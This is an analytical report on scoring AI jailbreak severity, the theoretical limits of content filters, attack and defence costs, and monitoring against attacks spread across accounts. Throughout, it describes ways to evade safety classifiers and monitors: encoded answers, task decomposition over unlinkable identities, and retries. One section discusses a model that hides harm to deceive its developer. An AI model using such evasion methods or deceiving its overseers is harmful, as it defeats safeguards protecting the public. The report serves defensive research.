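The vulnerability still has a CVSS score of 10 and remains dangerous on any unpatched server. CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. The CJS approach is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But falling CJS scores don't show that the world is getting safer, because scores also fall when dangerous tools become easier to obtain.

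The same rule makes each developer's score depend on its competitors. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers have a new tool, and jailbreaks of other companies' models are rated less severe. The reasoning can even become circular. If two equally capable models have jailbreaks that expose the same skill, each company could rate its own jailbreak at zero because attackers can use the other company's model. To prevent this, a scale has to specify whether a jailbroken model counts as an available tool.

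Anthropic's comparison for Amazon's technique was fairly careful in stating that the other models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described the wider problem of choosing a baseline as an open question on which companies might benefit from a common approach.

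### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum published its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft and also covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic co-founded the Forum, although it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new version.

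| | Anthropic's CJS | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope |
| How soon it could cause harm | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery |
| Score for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3, as on its other axes |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
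| If there is no capability gain | The result is CJS-0 | Existing policies and security ratings apply |
| Status | Early draft | Version 1.0, open for comments until 21 December 2026 |

The Forum groups capability gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as likelihood. Ease of deployment scores 0 if a knowledgeable person has to keep steering the model, and 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. Ease of discovery scores 0 if finding the technique takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

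The assessor adds the severity and likelihood scores, but capability gain also limits how low or high the rating can go. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain unless it produced a better one. The Forum stresses that a 0 does not make a jailbreak harmless.

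The largest difference from CJS is in the top score for capability gain. Anthropic's top score depends on how much the jailbreak would help an expert, which is partly a matter of opinion. The Forum gives its top score when the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. Testers can measure this by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and a version without safeguards, much as Anthropic's bounties compare answers with those of an unguarded model. They would still have to check separately what attackers can already do with existing tools, because a jailbreak could remove every safeguard from a weak model without giving attackers anything new.

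Kumari reports that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and revise it in response to comments. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings.

### How much the score depends on the assessor

Both frameworks require an assessor to judge which tools are widely available, how skilled the attacker is and how much help counts as significant. The Forum's four scores add up to at most 12, so if one assessor is one point stricter than another on every axis, their totals differ by 4, a third of the range. Having several people score the same jailbreaks independently would show how common such differences are.

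The severity rating is especially sensitive to the capability gain score. Under Anthropic's draft, a public jailbreak that is broad and easy to use gets CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its rating could jump several levels if another assessor scores the gain as 1. The two sides also disagreed about capability gain in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would get 0 and the scoring would stop. An official who believed that it opened up Mythos-level skills might give it 3 or 4. Using the scale would have made the exact disagreement clear, but the two sides would still have needed a test on harder vulnerabilities to decide who was right.

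Some of this subjectivity is avoidable. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score out of 10 that uses measured quantities:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.30 × *RT* + 0.30 × *FD*)

In 0DIN's severity formula, *BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models it affects. *RT* is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *FD* is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. Two people with the same test results would get the same score, but the score depends on weights 0DIN chose and doesn't reflect what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. A jailbreak that reveals only common knowledge could therefore get a high score.

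The newsletter Resilient Cyber expects the new scales to share another weakness with CVSS, which rates a flaw without considering where it occurs. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS leaves each organisation to adjust scores for its own situation, and according to the newsletter most never do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now uses a decision framework instead of CVSS scores to set federal deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities.

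The people who score jailbreaks may also have an interest in the result. Anthropic published its draft days after losing 18 days of sales of its newest model, and it says the draft would have given the jailbreak that caused the loss the lowest possible rating. The draft could still be right, since severity should depend on what an attacker gains. But a developer has the best access to the evidence and the strongest reason to find that other models can do what the jailbroken model did. It can also influence the discoverability score, which is lower if the finder agrees to keep the jailbreak confidential.

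Other possible assessors also have interests. Amazon reported the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic and is helping to write the scale. Before June, the Trump administration had a long-running dispute with Anthropic over what its models could do and how people could use them. Anthropic has said it will respond immediately to jailbreaks in the most severe class, but it has not proposed a severity level at which a government should withdraw a model.

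Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body, such as the security organisation OWASP, to maintain the scale. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, now at version 0.8, and the newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from government agencies, banks and universities, so the developers would have less control over the scale than they do now.

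## Theoretical limits of filtering and the costs on each side

A developer that blocks one jailbreak, as Anthropic did with the one Amazon reported, may soon have to block another. Several mathematical results suggest that, for some rules, developers can never block every jailbreak. The results don't show how much the next attack will cost or whether it will be worth the effort.

### Rules that no filter can apply perfectly

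A filter that enforces a ban on malicious software has to work out what a program would do before anyone runs it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connects this task to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. Under the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. No filter can therefore sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless.

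A list of banned words avoids this problem because the filter only has to compare text, but an attacker can evade it by paraphrasing or using a code. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but point out that malware is still hard to detect in practice.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

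A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. In a numbered list of all possible texts, a filter that failed only on numbers 1, 10, 100 and so on would make seven mistakes in the first million texts. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate and doesn't show that filters are ineffective. They recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate for a particular use and kind of attacker.

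If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter is possible in principle, because it could check each answer against a complete list of forbidden ones. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10<sup>50</sup> different answers of just ten tokens, so nobody could write the list.

### Coded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies even to short texts. Encoded harmful instructions are as dangerous as plain ones if the user can decode them. The argument assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and that the filter checks only the answer and has no access to the encoding. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything. The first assumption overstated the abilities of 2023 models, which often made mistakes when transforming text.

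Their third argument is that harmless parts can be combined into something harmful. Ransomware, for example, combines functions that ordinary software also needs, and someone could request each function in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination.

The attacker needs to know which parts to request and how to fit them together. In the extreme case, a model could supply every letter of a forbidden text, but only someone who already knew the text could request the letters in the right order. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about attackers with some expertise than about the complete novices whom Anthropic's weapons classifiers are mainly meant to stop.

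### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want a filter to use much less compute than the main model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some models respond to harmful prompts that are indistinguishable from innocent ones to any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.

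The theorem shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues designed one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived flaws have caused real losses before, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This precedent is a good reason to look for similar flaws in real models, but it isn't evidence that Claude or GPT has one.

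Ball and colleagues also considered output filters that read both the prompt and the answer and can use more compute than the model. Their proof that these filters can also fail assumes a malicious model that hides harm in its answers, and a kind of harm that is very hard to compute. In an ordinary jailbreak, the model is trying to help the user, and a chemist could recognise usable instructions for a nerve agent. The result is therefore more relevant to a model that deceives its developer than to the jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounties.

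*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The proof doesn't cover output filters or classifiers that can reject a prompt, so it doesn't directly apply to the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

### What exchange classifiers and probes escape

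Exchange classifiers and probes have access to more of the model's work than the filters in some of these proofs:

| Result | Exchange classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can judge every program | Still applies | Still applies |
| Coded answers defeat filters that read only answers | Escapes, because it also reads the request | Escapes, because it reads the model's activations |
| Fast prompt filters miss some harmful prompts | Escapes if the answer reveals the harm | Outside the proof, because it works inside the model |
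| Output filters miss harm that a malicious model hides | Still applies | Outside the proof |
| Harmless parts can make a harmful whole | Still applies | Still applies |

The request often explains how the answer is coded, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their argument about coded answers doesn't cover filters that read both.

Probes may also be able to detect disguised requests, because a model that decodes such a request has to represent its meaning somewhere. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for missing this information. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's architecture and weights, so it doesn't rule out probes. But this doesn't show that probes are reliable. Glukhov and colleagues, who also left internal methods out of their analysis, expected guarantees for such methods to be hard to establish.

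The first limit in the table probably applies to probes. Amer and colleagues' theorem covers any filter that can compute its verdict from the prompt and the answer. Probes use the model's activations, which a computer with a copy of the model can calculate from the same text.

Exact enforcement is easier for actions than for text. According to Amer and colleagues, a monitor that can observe and stop every action of a running program can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. For example, a company could prevent its email assistant from writing to outside addresses, whatever instructions an incoming message contains. This approach is more useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the harm from a jailbreak often comes later, when a person acts on the answer.

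### Attacks that exist but aren't worth making

Even if a successful attack always exists, it may expose the attacker, ruin the answer or take too many resources to find. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore argues that defenders should aim to make attacks impractical enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

Defenders can rely less than before on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the loss of quality that jailbreaks often cause and found it across a range of attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. It tried ten ways of asking each question to find how much ability an attacker could recover.

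Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. More capable models were better at working through the disguise and still had enough capacity to answer the question. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, with an average across all models of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on biology questions that mainly tested recall.

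Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The advice is sensible, although the study covers only one company's models. Multiple-choice tests may also understate how much jailbreaks reduce performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

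### A simple cost account

An attacker pays for labour, queries and lost accounts:

cost = *w* · *h* + *q* · *n* + *a* · *m*

Here *h* is the number of hours and *w* the hourly wage, *n* is the number of queries and *q* the price of each, and *m* is the number of accounts lost and *a* the cost of replacing one. If a perfect answer is worth *V* and the jailbreak destroys a fraction *d* of that value, the attack is worthwhile only if

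(1 − *d*) · *V* > cost

For example, an attacker spends 40 hours at $100 an hour and sends 10,000 queries at one cent each. The service flags half the queries and closes an account after 20 flags, so the attacker loses 250 accounts, which cost $10 each to replace. The attack costs $4,000 + $100 + $2,500 = $6,600. If a perfect answer is worth $10,000, the attacker loses $600 when the answer's quality falls by 40%, but makes $2,600 when it falls by 8%.

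If the service closes accounts after five flags instead of 20, the attacker loses 1,000 accounts and the total rises to $14,100. Doubling the price of a query would add only $100. These numbers are invented, but they show why prices based on queries alone can mislead. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which presents its automated attack on the best-defended classifiers, notes that the method took months to develop and that the test accounts were exempt from bans. An outsider would have to pay for both the labour and the accounts.

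The attacker pays most of the labour cost only once. If 100 people use the jailbreak, the $4,000 comes to $40 each. A developer who repairs the weakness within a day can prevent much of this sharing, so fast repairs can matter as much as strong classifiers. This reasoning applies less well to a government or a terrorist group, which may value the answer far above any market price.

Defenders have to spend money on compute and staff, and they also have to deal with false positives. Compute has become a minor cost for Anthropic, whose latest published design adds about 1%. Staff can cost more. If a service produces 5,000 false flags a day, reviewing one in ten of them for five minutes each takes about 42 staff hours a day. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that defences can also worsen performance on ordinary tasks, and that evaluations of defences usually measure only some of these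 side effects.

Each repair divides the costs differently:

| Repair | Extra burden on attackers | Effect on the developer and its users |
|---|---|---|
| Block one known wording | Little, if a small change gets through | A little staff time |
| Retrain the classifier against a class of attacks | Labour to find another method | Staff time and more false positives on similar harmless requests |
| Read the answer together with the request | Labour to find a better disguise | More compute |
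| Screen all traffic with a probe | Labour to beat two different detectors | Less compute than a large classifier on all traffic |
| Make the classifier react at a lower score | More failed queries | More false positives |
| Close accounts after repeated flags | Lost accounts and a slower search | Staff time and some wrongful closures |
| Require payment or proof of identity | Fewer and more expensive accounts | Less privacy and less access for legitimate users |

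Screening with a probe is the most attractive of these fixes because it can increase the attacker's burden while reducing the developer's. Several of the others place some of the burden on ordinary users.

### Watching an account instead of an exchange

A single flag is weak evidence against a user, but a pattern of flags is much stronger. Batch-level monitoring relies on this difference.

At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless account with 1,000 exchanges should receive 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 flags on average. If false flags are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.02%. Among a million such accounts, about 170 would reach five flags by chance, and almost certainly none would reach ten. Someone developing a jailbreak might trigger the classifier in 5% of 1,000 exchanges and collect 50 flags, so the account would stand out even if the classifier missed the other 950.

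UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because its own automated attack is difficult to stop by judging one interaction at a time. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) likewise argues that red-team research should consider the whole deployed system, including the developer's ability to detect and ban malicious users. Monitoring causes attackers to lose more accounts and forces them to work more slowly.

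### Specialists collect flags too

Some harmless users get more false flags than others, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above. A toxicologist or a penetration tester asks questions close to the forbidden subjects every day. If the classifier flags 2% of a toxicologist's exchanges, 1,000 exchanges produce 20 flags, far more than an average user would get by chance.

Malicious users may also be much rarer than specialists. If 1,000 harmless specialists and 10 attackers each have at least 20 flags, automatically banning every account with that many flags would shut out 100 specialists for every attacker. The developer therefore has to take on the added cost of having people read the flagged exchanges or of giving specialists a way to prove who they are.

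### Attackers can spread their activity

Attackers can also divide their work among many accounts. If the attacker with 50 flags in 1,000 exchanges spread those exchanges over 100 accounts, ten on each, about 40 of the accounts would receive at least one flag. A million harmless accounts with ten exchanges each would produce about 5,000 flags, nearly all on separate accounts, so the 40 would be hard to find by counting flags per account.

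In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that connects such accounts by the content of their requests. A standard monitor first scores each request. The system then groups similar requests from different users, and if a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. This check is rare, so there is almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

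The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false positive rate, the best standard monitor caught 55%. When there were only ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, their monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks, depending on its settings.

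Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. The monitor unexpectedly also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same text even after switching accounts. This reuse weakens the advantage of spreading the work across accounts.

The monitor still missed about a third of the attacks in the larger test, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The 1.47% rate is also high for a popular product, although it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% because it counts conversations rather than queries. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

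### When no monitor can link the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting less favourable to defenders. It assumes that attackers can open accounts with no visible connection to one another, and that harmless users request the same pieces of code as attackers. The two groups differ only in what they do with the answers outside the service. Neither a classifier's score nor the model's activations can reveal that difference, because both depend only on what the service receives.

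Sun and colleagues calculated how well an ideal monitor could do if attackers had one attempt at each request. If every harmless user also appeared under a new identity, the monitor had to refuse 17.5% of the matching harmless requests to stop all the attacks. If harmless users kept recognisable accounts, the monitor could treat new accounts as riskier and had to refuse only 0.8%.

Retries removed most of this advantage. With recognisable accounts and a 1% limit on wrongful refusals, 37% of attacks succeeded when attackers had two attempts at each request, and 92% when they had sixteen. None of the ten policies tested reliably stopped the attacks within the study's limits on false positives. One policy, adapted from Brown and colleagues' work, blocked nothing within those limits in the main test.

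The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks into general coding and web traffic, where the presence of similar suspicious requests helped reveal attacks. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by matching the requests. They also used artificial programming tasks and set no fixed limit on how many new identities attackers could have. Real traffic probably lies between these cases, but neither study measured it.

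Sun and colleagues propose remedies that include reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and tighter control over what users can do with the model's tools. Requiring a separate bank card for every account makes it difficult for one person to open thousands, but it also excludes legitimate users without a card and makes anonymous use harder.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. To find a slow attack, a developer has to keep conversations and compare them with those of other customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Keeping conversations longer than Anthropic's 30 days for Fable 5 would help catch attackers who work more slowly, but would also leave more private material that employees, courts or thieves could access. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one option. These might let a service limit the number of accounts per person without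 learning anyone's name, although it would still need to examine the conversations.

### Moving to a less protected model

Attackers can avoid all these costs by choosing another model, so what matters is the lowest cost among the models that can do the job. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the price of a universal jailbreak at $58 for one model and over $14,200 for another. If both models were equally useful for an attack, raising the higher price to $100,000 would protect nobody, because the attacker would still pay $58.

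Users can turn off the classifiers on open-weight models, and the developer has no account to close. The attacker still pays for hardware, but the developer cannot learn from failed attempts because the queries never reach its servers.

A less protected model may not be good enough for an attacker's purposes, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers attackers who combine a weak local model with a stronger, guarded one. Sun and colleagues included only tasks that an open model without refusals had failed to complete alone. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% when it could use the stronger GPT-5.2.

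These results suggest that safeguards on the strongest models still deny attackers useful abilities that open models lack. They also suggest that open models make guarded services harder to protect, because an attacker can use one to plan the work and combine the answers without the developer seeing. Guarding the stronger model stops helping once an open model can complete the task alone, because the attacker no longer needs to get past a classifier.
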